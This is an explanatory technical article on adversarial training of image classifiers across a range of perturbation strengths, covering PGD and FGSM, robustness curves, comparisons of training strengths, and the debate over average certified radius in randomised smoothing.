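# Adversarial training over a continuous range of perturbation strengths

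## Adversarial training and the choice of a perturbation strength

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models, chiefly image classifiers, to resist inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. During training, an attack alters each example to increase the current model's error as much as possible within a set limit, and the model learns from the altered version. This limit is the perturbation strength, written ε (epsilon). The developer usually fixes one value of ε before training begins, but can instead train over a range from zero to some maximum.

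### Adversarial examples and their size

Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. The best-known one is from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Its authors added a pattern too faint for a person to notice to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most one level on the 256-level scale of an 8-bit image.

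An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Networks often receive these values rescaled to between 0 and 1, so one step is 1/255. A strength of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to eight steps in either direction.

That way of counting uses the L-infinity norm. A norm gives the size of a perturbation δ, which has one entry for every colour value in the image, as a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one entry. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an L-infinity size of 8/255 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Shifting a single entry by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms, which is small for L2 but very large for L-infinity. An L-infinity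 limit therefore permits a slight change to every entry, while an L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in one spot.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such slight changes matter with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε times the number of inputs times the average absolute weight. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the sum grows by about 96 times that average. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out in the sum.

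### The min-max objective and how training approximates it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximisation, in brackets, searches for the perturbation within strength ε that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. With ε = 0, no perturbation is allowed and the formula becomes ordinary training, as Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*.

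The worst perturbation has a formula for a few simple models. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) notes that deep networks have no such formula. Training them therefore requires a new search for the worst perturbation each time the parameters change. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255 and seven PGD steps of size 2/255), one training step on a batch of images runs as follows.

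1. Random start. Draw a perturbation at random from the permitted box, so that each pixel value begins somewhere between −8 and +8 from its original.
2. Gradient step. Compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, keep only the sign of each response, and move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Projection. Return any value that has left the box to its edge. A pixel at +7 that steps to +9 goes back to +8. Clip the image to the valid range of 0 to 255 as well. Repeat the gradient step and the projection until the seven steps are used up.
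4. Parameter update. Hold the attacked images fixed, compute the loss on them with their correct labels, and adjust θ to lower it, exactly as in ordinary training.

For an L2 limit the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε instead of clipping each value.

The last step treats the attacked image as a constant, although it depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum, but neither condition holds for a real network. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based searches would do little better, though they could all miss a perturbation with a higher loss.

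The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the one-step version. It starts from the original image, computes one gradient, and moves every pixel value by the full ε at once:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The result already lies on the edge of the box, so it only needs clipping to valid pixel values. The parameter update is then the same as before. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, this single step finds the exact worst case. For a deep network it relies on a linear approximation of a curved loss, and ε affects whether that approximation is accurate enough for FGSM to replace PGD, which takes more computation. Mądry and colleagues found that at small strengths the loss is often close enough to linear inside the box that FGSM gives nearly the same result as PGD. At large strengths,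 their FGSM-trained networks fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that minimises the loss on the clean image plus a weighted penalty for how much the prediction changes under the worst perturbation within ε. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks for testing trained models. A model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

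### Where 8/255 comes from

In all of these methods, ε sets the size of the box that perturbations must stay within. During training it limits the inner maximisation, and so appears in the projection step of PGD and the step length of FGSM. At test time it sets the strength of the attack. The mathematics does not determine ε, so someone has to choose its value in both cases.

Two arguments set bounds on the perturbation strength. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should ignore any change smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit image can't record it. Mądry and colleagues observed that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5, or about 128/255, can turn any picture uniformly grey, which defeats every classifier. Neither argument gives a reason to choose 8/255 from the wide range between these bounds.

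A strength of 8/255 became customary through use. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, which they listed as a setting without arguing for it over other values. They also published their code and invited others to attack the network, which gave anyone claiming an improvement a reason to use the same strength. Zhang and colleagues trained TRADES at 0.031, which is 8/255 rounded down, and compared its 56.61% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with the earlier model's 47.04%. Croce and Hein tested published defences with AutoAttack, including 25 deterministic CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and three more at 0.031. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), still uses 8/255.

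The usual perturbation strength varies by dataset. In the L∞ norm, Croce and Hein list 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In the L2 norm, they list 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. Large values make some sense for MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the digits after heavy changes. But the L∞ value for ImageNet is half the one for CIFAR-10, and it would be odd if attackers were that much more limited with ImageNet's photographs than with CIFAR-10's smaller ones.

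Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, call ε and the norm "somewhat arbitrary choices", though they grant the usual defence of small strengths, that people often fail to see the change. They point out that a norm can only approximate human perception, since the same change may be easier to notice in one image than in another. An attacker also has no reason to stay within 8/255 if 10/255 works better.

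### Accuracy, margins and the robustness curve

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and it depends on both the attack and its strength, so both must be stated. One CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a published robust accuracy of 47.04% at 8/255. Under AutoAttack at the same strength, its robust accuracy was 44.04%.

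Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve. It starts at the clean accuracy and, under a perfect attack, can only fall, because every perturbation available at a small strength is still available at a larger one. Behind the curve lies a quantity that belongs to each image separately, the margin: the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify that image, or zero if the model gets it wrong already. Writing m(x) for the margin of image x, the robust accuracy over n test images is

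$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\big[m(x)>\varepsilon\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the margin exceeds ε and 0 otherwise. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use this form.

Suppose model A has the following margins on ten images, in units of 1/255: 0, 1.5, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 20. Nine exceed zero, so the clean accuracy is 90%. Seven exceed 4 and four exceed 8, so the accuracy is 70% at strength 4 and 40% at strength 8. Conversely, the drop of 30 points between these strengths means that three of the ten images have margins in that interval. The area under the whole curve equals the average margin, which is 7.35 here. Now suppose model B misclassifies two images even without a perturbation and has a margin of 8.5 on each of the other eight.

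| Strength (in 1/255) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 80% |
| 8 | 40% | 80% |
| 10 | 20% | 0% |

A benchmark at 8/255 would rank B far ahead. But B's robust accuracy is zero at 10/255, and its average margin, 6.8, is the smaller of the two.

The numbers are invented, but real curves cross too. Scionis and colleagues re-ranked published defences with AutoAttack at strengths other than the benchmark's. In the L2 norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and in L-infinity all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) had already objected, in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, that a measurement at one strength misses properties visible only in the full curve. However, a measured curve lies on or above the true one, because an attack can miss the smallest successful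 perturbation. An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of size 9 proves that the margin is at most 9, but a better attack might succeed with 7.

A toy problem from Zhang and colleagues shows how the perturbation strength can decide which model is better. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label flips at regular intervals of width w. A classifier that follows these intervals makes no mistakes on clean data. One that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, with or without an attack. Zhang and colleagues set the attacker's strength to w, which makes the first classifier fail on every point. At a strength r of up to w/2, it fails only on points within r of a border, a share of roughly 2r/w. It therefore makes fewer errors under attack than the constant classifier when r is below w/4, and more when r is above w/4.

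Training at one ε evaluates a model at a single perturbation strength r. The box of perturbations allowed at 8/255 contains the box allowed at 4/255, so a model trained at 8/255 has some defence against an attack at 4/255. But the objective counts only the worst loss in the larger box, so a model gets no credit for a lower loss nearer the original image. The effect on robustness at other strengths has to be measured. How would training on every strength from zero to a chosen maximum change the robustness curve and the compute needed for training?

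## How models trained at one strength perform at others

Training over a range of strengths is worthwhile only if a model trained at one strength does badly at others. Researchers check this by training several models, each at a different fixed strength, and attacking each one at every strength. The results form a grid with a row for each training strength and a column for each test strength.

### A grid of five strengths

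Hou and Liu (2026) built such grids in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* as baselines for their own network, which takes the perturbation strength as an input. They used PGD to train separate models at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 for two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and the much larger WideResNet-28-10. They did this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The table gives the percentage accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models under a 20-step PGD attack.

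| Training strength | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 32.41 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 | 65.64 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 | 69.25 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 | 70.62 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 | 69.79 |

Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy against attacks of the same size by 29 points. This protection falls quickly as attacks get stronger. About 73% of the test images have margins between zero and 8/255 for this model, compared with 41% for the model trained at 8/255.

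Training at too small a strength does more harm than training at too large a one. Under an attack of 8/255, the model trained at 1/255 is 22.6 points behind the one trained at 8/255, but under an attack of 1/255 it is only 6.5 points ahead.

How much clean accuracy adversarial training loses also depends on the dataset. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, switching from ordinary training to adversarial training at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy from 75.42% to 55.62%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same change lowers it by about nine points, and training at 1/255 lowers it only slightly, from 60.40% to 60.23%.

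### Does the matching model win?

Hou and Liu describe their results as "diagonal dominance", meaning that the best model at each test strength is nearly always the one trained at that strength. The table shows an exception at a test strength of 4/255, where the model trained at 8/255 scores 65.71% and the model trained at 4/255 scores 65.51%.

Across all three datasets and both networks, the model trained at the tested strength does best in 24 of 30 columns. Twelve of the 30 are weak tests of the claim, because ordinary training should do best when there is no attack, and the grid has no model trained above 8/255 that could do better at that strength. In the other 18 columns, the matching model loses six times, always to the model trained at the next higher strength. This happens at 4/255 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at both 1/255 and 2/255 for WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and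 Tiny-ImageNet.

Some of the wins for the matching model, the one trained at the strength used in the test, are tiny. With WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it leads by 0.05 points at 1/255 and by 0.01 at 2/255. Hou and Liu give one number per table cell and no spread between training runs, so differences this small could be chance. The matching model's largest defeat is by 1.6 points, under AutoAttack at 2/255, where the WideResNet model trained at 4/255 beats it.

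Their text experiment fits the claim even less well. They trained a classifier based on the language model BERT to sort news articles, and attacked it with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones. Strength here is how far a replacement may differ in meaning, as measured by word embeddings. They trained and tested at six thresholds from 0 to 0.9, and the model trained at the test threshold performed best only at 0.9. That model was also the best of the fixed-strength models at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

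### Training above the attack strength

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, found that the best training strength is usually higher than the attack strength. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at strengths from 0 to 12/255 in steps of 1/255, and WideResNet-28-10 over the same range in steps of 2/255. For each attack strength, the next table compares the model trained at that strength with the best model, again under 20-step PGD. The number in brackets is the best model's training strength in units of 1/255.

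| Attack strength | ResNet-18, matching | ResNet-18, best | WideResNet, matching | WideResNet, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 77.85 | 79.08 (4) | 81.77 | 82.67 (4) |
| 4/255 | 65.46 | 68.50 (8) | 70.87 | 72.80 (6) |
| 6/255 | 55.59 | 59.12 (10) | 62.01 | 63.28 (10) |
| 8/255 | 48.77 | 52.53 (12) | 53.72 | 55.81 (10) |

Sridhar and colleagues recommend "overdesigning", which means raising the training strength until the error on validation images gets worse. The exact stopping point matters little, because accuracy changes slowly near the best value. For ResNet-18 and an attack of 6/255, the best training strength is 11/255 according to their main text, 9/255 according to their appendix and 10/255 according to their table, but the three models' accuracies are within half a percentage point of each other.

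Against a 4/255 attack, the matching model does much better relative to the model trained at 8/255 in Hou and Liu's grid than in Sridhar and colleagues' results. The difference comes from the models trained at 8/255. Sridhar and colleagues' model reaches 68.50% against that attack, while Hou and Liu's reaches only 65.71%. The two ResNet-18 models trained at 4/255 are practically equal, at 65.51% and 65.46%.

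One possible cause is overfitting. Sridhar and colleagues kept the best checkpoint, from epoch 76 of 200, just after the first cut in the learning rate. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs and mention no early stopping. Their ResNet-18 model trained at 8/255 reaches only 31.29% accuracy under AutoAttack at that strength. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports 48.58% in the same test for a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, and lists early stopping among the techniques that improve robustness. If overfitting hurts most at large strengths, it would make training above the attack strength look less useful than it is. But the two groups also used different batch sizes, and nobody has run the comparison that would isolate the cause.

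Other evidence suggests a smaller benefit than Sridhar and colleagues found. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained at 8.8/255 and 9.6/255 for tests at 8/255 and saw only a marginal improvement. Training above the test strength is also used in certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of relying on an attack. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) uses a training strength of 0.4 on MNIST for tests at 0.3, to reduce overfitting.

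With one-step attacks, increasing the training strength can destroy the model's robustness. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), a CIFAR-10 model trained at 8/255 with FGSM from a random start had 46.08% accuracy under PGD at that strength. Training at 12/255 instead reduced accuracy under the same attack to zero.

Both grids support the claim that the best training strength rises with the attack strength and that no single model is best everywhere. This is weaker than diagonal dominance, because the best model for an attack of 4/255 may well be one trained at 6/255 or 8/255.

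### Why not train at the largest strength?

Training at a somewhat larger strength than the attack's often helps, but training at the largest strength an attacker could plausibly use lowers accuracy on clean images and under weak attacks. Sridhar and colleagues' ResNet-18 model trained at 12/255 is their best against an attack of 8/255, but its accuracy against an attack of 2/255 is 71.01%, eight points below that of their best model against that attack.

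They describe the clean accuracies of their models as similar, at around 85%, which makes the loss of accuracy from adversarial training look small. But their ordinarily trained model had a clean accuracy of only 85.58%, almost ten points less than Hou and Liu's. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) independently reports clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 94.66% with ordinary training, 89.51% with adversarial training at 4/255, and 84.79% at 8/255, which are close to Hou and Liu's numbers.

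The loss of accuracy can be larger outside everyday photographs. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained medical image classifiers with TRADES at 4/255. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, accuracy averaged over the classes fell from 88.55% to 76.08%. The same training raised accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions from 24.89% to 45.78%. A small strength may be enough for corruptions too. Sridhar and colleagues' ResNet-18 was most accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images when trained at 2/255, averaging 81.97%, compared with 69.37% at 12/255.

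At still larger strengths, training may fail altogether. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that the training loss stopped falling above a strength of about 0.35 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Overfitting can't explain this, because the loss was measured on the training images. At 0.4 on MNIST, they tried other optimisers, learning rates and architectures, and batch sizes from 16 to 10,000, but none of these helped. Training with FGSM lowered the loss, but the resulting model only appeared robust, because its gradients pointed the attack in the wrong direction.

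Training at 0.4 succeeded when it started from a network already trained at 0.3. After five more epochs, the network classified 90% of test images correctly under a 0.4 attack, and stronger versions of PGD did not significantly lower this. A robust solution therefore existed, but training from random weights had failed to reach it. At 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey, the same approach seemed to give 80% accuracy, but a stronger attack reduced accuracy to between 14% and 20%.

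Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, explain how a large strength can obstruct training, and a small example of theirs shows the mechanism. Take a model with one parameter θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). Without an attack, making θ more negative always lowers the loss. An attacker who can shift x by up to ε raises the loss to

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta)=\log\big(1+\exp(\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|)\big)$$

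With ε = 0.6, the exponent is 0.4θ for negative θ, so a more negative θ still helps. With ε = 1.2, it is −0.2θ, which grows as θ becomes more negative. The loss then rises in both directions from θ = 0, so the model does best by ignoring its input. Liu and colleagues proved that the same thing happens to any linear classifier at a large enough strength. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but these usually start with weights near zero. In experiments, larger strengths made it harder for networks to leave this region, and some ended up giving every image the same label.

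The example also has a kink at θ = 0, where the slope jumps by ε. For more general models with a smooth loss, Liu and colleagues derived the bound

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The constants L<sub>θθ</sub> and L<sub>θx</sub> limit how fast the gradient can change with the parameters and with the input, respectively. Even if θ₁ and θ₂ are almost identical, the bound on the difference between their gradients still includes the term 2εL<sub>θx</sub>. This is because a tiny parameter update can make a different perturbation the worst one, which changes the gradient abruptly. The larger ε is, the larger this jump can be, and the harder it is to predict the direction of the next gradient step from the current one.

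Later work confirms that training at large strengths is difficult, though possible at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with PGD at 16/255. It scored 26.73% under a strong gradient-based attack of that size, compared with 15.77% for a model trained at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was 64.93%, lower than the other model's 81.12%. With TRADES, the model trained at 16/255 scored 10.10% under the same attack, while the one trained at 8/255 scored 19.27%. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) describes the same optimisation problem and avoids it by using half the strength in the initial epochs.

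Even with better optimisation, the labels would still be a problem at large perturbation strengths. Addepalli and colleagues show a picture of a frog that, after a perturbation of 16/255, looks partly like a deer. Adversarial training still requires the model to answer "frog", so at such strengths it can penalise predictions that match what a person would see.

### One specialist per strength

The direct solution is to train a separate model for each strength and use whichever suits the attack. Hou and Liu note that the amount of training grows in proportion to the number of strengths. Their five ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10 required five full training runs and have 55.87 million parameters in total, compared with 11.17 million for one model. Covering every multiple of 1/255 from 0 to 8/255 would take nine models.

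A developer could probably manage with fewer models. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 grid, the model trained at 4/255 is not the most accurate at any test strength, so a developer who always knew the attack strength could drop it without losing accuracy. They would switch to the model trained at 8/255 once attacks reached 4/255. That model was also the most accurate at 5, 6 and 7/255, strengths at which Hou and Liu trained no model. But the model trained at 4/255 has the highest average accuracy over the five test strengths, so it is the best choice for a developer who can keep only one model and considers those five strengths equally likely.

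A more basic weakness of models trained at one strength is that the defender has to pick one before knowing the strength of the attack, which an attacker has no reason to reveal. Running all the models together doesn't solve this problem. Hou and Liu also tested an ensemble with the combined size of five ResNet-18 models. Its accuracy averaged 65.14% over the five test strengths, less than that of the single model trained at 4/255, and was only 20.13% at 8/255.

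## The objective that averages over strengths, and why it is intractable

Instead of choosing one strength, a developer can choose only a maximum, E, and train against all strengths from 0 to E. The inner maximisation gives the worst-case loss at strength ε:

$$M_\theta(\varepsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The integrated objective averages this loss over the range of strengths and over the data:

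$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\int_0^E w(\varepsilon)\,M_\theta(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon\Big]$$

The weighting w(ε) sets how much each strength counts. It is never negative and integrates to 1, so it is a probability distribution over strengths. The integral is therefore the expected worst-case loss for a strength drawn from that distribution, and Hou and Liu write their training objective as this expectation. Because the maximum is inside the integral, the attacker searches separately at each strength and may find quite different perturbations at 2/255 and 8/255.

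### Choosing the weighting

The simplest weighting is uniform, w(ε) = 1/E. A point mass, which puts all the weight on one strength, recovers fixed-strength training. With half the weight at zero and half at 8/255, the model trains equally on clean and attacked images. Hou and Liu train their network on the five strengths from their grid, giving strength zero a probability of M/(M + 4) and dividing the rest equally among the other four. M = 1 makes all five equally likely, while M = 4 leaves half of the training images clean.

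Since a larger ε only adds to the allowed perturbations, the worst-case loss never falls as ε grows, and the average lies between the clean loss and the loss at E:

$$M_\theta(0)\ \le\ \int_0^E w(\varepsilon)\,M_\theta(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon\ \le\ M_\theta(E)$$

This holds only if the network is the same at every strength. Hou and Liu's network takes ε as an input, so its predictions change with the strength, and its loss could in principle be lower at 8/255 than at 4/255.

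The average also depends on where the loss rises between zero and E. Suppose two networks each have a loss of 0.2 on a clean image and 2.0 at 8/255. The first network's loss jumps from 0.2 to 2.0 at a strength of 1/255, and the second's at 7/255. Both have the same loss under fixed-strength training at 8/255. With uniform weighting up to 8/255, the first has an average loss of 1.775 and the second 0.425.

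A single set of parameters has to serve all the strengths, so its average loss can't be lower than that of specialists that are each optimal at their own strength. In Hou and Liu's grid for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the best fixed-strength model at each of the five test strengths gives an average accuracy of 74.0%, while the best single model averages 70.6%. If those specialists were optimal, training one ordinary network on the average loss could gain at most 3.4 points over the best single model. Real specialists fall short of the optimum, so this is only a rough limit.

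### Average robust accuracy and the margin

Training uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. Accuracy corresponds to the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. With the 0-1 loss and uniform weighting over strengths, the average follows directly from the margins.

For an image x with margin m(x), the share of strengths between 0 and E that the model withstands is

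$$\frac{1}{E}\int_0^E \mathbf{1}\big[m(x)>\varepsilon\big]\,d\varepsilon=\frac{\min(m(x),E)}{E}$$

because the bracket equals 1 until ε reaches the margin and 0 from then on. Averaging over n test images gives the average robust accuracy:

$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\frac{\min(m(x),E)}{E}$$

With E = 8/255, an image with a margin of 6/255 contributes 75%, and an image with a margin of 8/255 or more contributes 100%. For any other weighting, each image contributes the share of the weight below its margin. The choice of w therefore determines how much each increase in the margin counts.

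The choice of E can still decide which model looks better. In the invented example from the first section, model A's ten margins range from 0 to 20/255, while model B has two margins of zero and eight of 8.5/255. With E = 8/255, the average robust accuracy is 68.1% for A and 80% for B. With E = 20/255, it is 36.8% for A and 34% for B. A overtakes B when E passes 14.5/255.

### Which model is safer?

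Suppose E is 8/255 and there are three test images. Model C has a margin of 7/255 on each of them. Model D has margins of 0, 0 and 9/255. At a strength of 8/255, C classifies none of the images correctly and D classifies one. But C has an average robust accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 33.3% for D.

D is the better defence against an attacker who always uses 8/255. Attackers have every reason to do so if a larger perturbation has no downside for them, and a uniform weighting is then a poor model of the threat. Uniform weighting makes more sense when larger changes are more likely to be noticed, or when different attackers have different limits. C classifies all three images correctly at any strength below 7/255, while D classifies one correctly throughout the range, so C makes fewer errors on average unless at least two thirds of attacks have a strength of 7/255 or more.

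The answer also depends on whose image is attacked. If each image shows a different person, only D protects the third person at 8/255, but it misclassifies the other two even without an attack. An attacker who needs one mistake on any image therefore succeeds against D without perturbing anything, but needs a perturbation of at least 7/255 against C.

### The dispute over average certified radius

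In an average, gains on one image can offset weakness on another. Raising one image's margin from 4/255 to 8/255 improves the average as much as raising another's from zero to 4/255, so a training method could score well by improving easy images while hard ones remain vulnerable to small perturbations.

Researchers have argued over this problem in randomised smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy with a base network and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p<sub>A</sub> of at least one half, no perturbation with an L2 size below σΦ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>) can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This distance, called the certified radius, is 1.28σ when p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9. It can't exceed the true margin.

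*MACER* (Zhai, Dan et al., 2020) compares models by their average certified radius, counting misclassified inputs as zero. This average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, just as the average margin equals the area under the robustness curve. The paper uses a single number because two curves are hard to compare when neither is higher everywhere. With σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the MACER model had a certified accuracy of 81% at radius zero and 43% at 0.75. SmoothAdv, an earlier method that adds adversarial training to smoothing, had 74% and 47%. MACER's average certified radius was higher, at 0.556 against 0.538.

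*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field should abandon this number. The paper's evaluation reverses the order of the two methods, with an average certified radius of 0.529 for MACER and 0.544 for SmoothAdv. Its main objection is that a useless classifier can score well. On a balanced two-class dataset, a classifier that always gives the same label is right on half the inputs, with p<sub>A</sub> = 1. Its certified radius on those inputs grows without limit as the number of noisy copies used for certification increases. With enough copies, its average radius exceeds that of a classifier that has p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 on every input.

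With the usual 100,000 copies, the largest possible certified radius is about 3.8σ, but the bias towards easy inputs remains. For σ = 1, raising p<sub>A</sub> from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. On an input that the model misclassifies, p<sub>A</sub> would have to rise from zero to 0.76 for the same gain, and an increase that leaves it below 0.5 adds nothing to the radius.

To test whether this bias could explain published progress, Sun and colleagues built a training method that favours easy inputs. It discards hard training images, shows images with large certified radii more often, and searches for noise that makes the network misclassify images it usually gets right. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this method had a higher average certified radius than all six earlier methods they compared it with. But its accuracy at radius zero was 59.3%, compared with 68.7% for plain training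 on noisy images. They warn that a face-recognition model could have a high average certified radius while never learning to recognise some difficult faces.

Capping the margin at E partly answers this objection. A constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, can't exceed 50% on balanced two-class data, however large its margins. With E = σ, the classifier with p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 everywhere reaches 100%, because its certified radius of 1.28σ is above the cap. But the constant classifier scores higher again once E exceeds about 2.56σ.

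The cap must therefore be low enough that many inputs reach it. The next table applies two caps to Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5. The last two columns are new estimates of average certified accuracy, linearly interpolated from their published values. CAT-RS has the highest average certified radius of the earlier methods.

| Training method | Average certified radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | Average up to 0.5 | Average up to 1.0 |
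|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.4% | 45.9% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.6% | 50.6% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.6% | 49.5% |

Plain training on noisy images ranks first with a cap of 0.5, and the method that favours easy inputs ranks last. With a cap of 1.0, both specialised methods score well above plain training. The second ranking may be right, because the specialised methods certify far more images at large radii, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress. But even with a low cap, a gain on one image can offset a loss on another.

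Zhai and colleagues also used a cap during training, mainly to keep the gradients from becoming too large. Once an input's radius reached 4σ, increasing it further no longer reduced their loss. Since the usual certification procedure can't confirm a radius above about 3.8σ, this cap was too high to help much with hard inputs.

The objection is weaker against the integrated objective when training uses cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is large for misclassified inputs and close to zero for confidently correct ones, so training focuses more on mistakes. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues found that the average gradient with respect to the parameters was 0.45 times as large for easy inputs as for hard ones in plain training on noisy images, and 4.28 times as large in CAT-RS. Low average cross-entropy still doesn't guarantee that every input is safe, so the individual margins or the whole robustness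 curve are worth reporting alongside any average.

For smoothing, Sun and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the full distribution of p<sub>A</sub>. One model is at least as good as another, regardless of how many noisy copies the certification uses, if for every value from 0.5 to 1 it has at least as large a share of inputs with p<sub>A</sub> above that value.

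### A linear classifier has an exact formula

For some simple models, we can compute both the maximum and the integral exactly. One example is a linear classifier with score a·x + b, labels y of +1 or −1, and the exponential loss exp(−z), where z = y(a·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right.

A perturbation δ changes z by y a·δ. The most that an attacker of strength ε can reduce z is ε‖a‖<sub>*</sub>, where ‖a‖<sub>*</sub> is the dual norm of the weights. For an L-infinity attack, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and for an L2 attack it is their Euclidean length. The worst-case loss is therefore

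$$M(\varepsilon)=e^{-z+\varepsilon\|a\|_*}$$

With uniform weighting, the integral also has an exact form:

$$\frac{1}{E}\int_0^E e^{-z+\varepsilon\|a\|_*}\,d\varepsilon=e^{-z}\,\frac{e^{E\|a\|_*}-1}{E\|a\|_*}$$

For a = 0, the fraction takes its limiting value of 1. The first factor is the clean loss and the second depends only on the weights and E, so averaging over strengths multiplies every example's clean loss by the same number, which grows with the size of the weights. Training can lower the objective by classifying the data better or by keeping the weights small.

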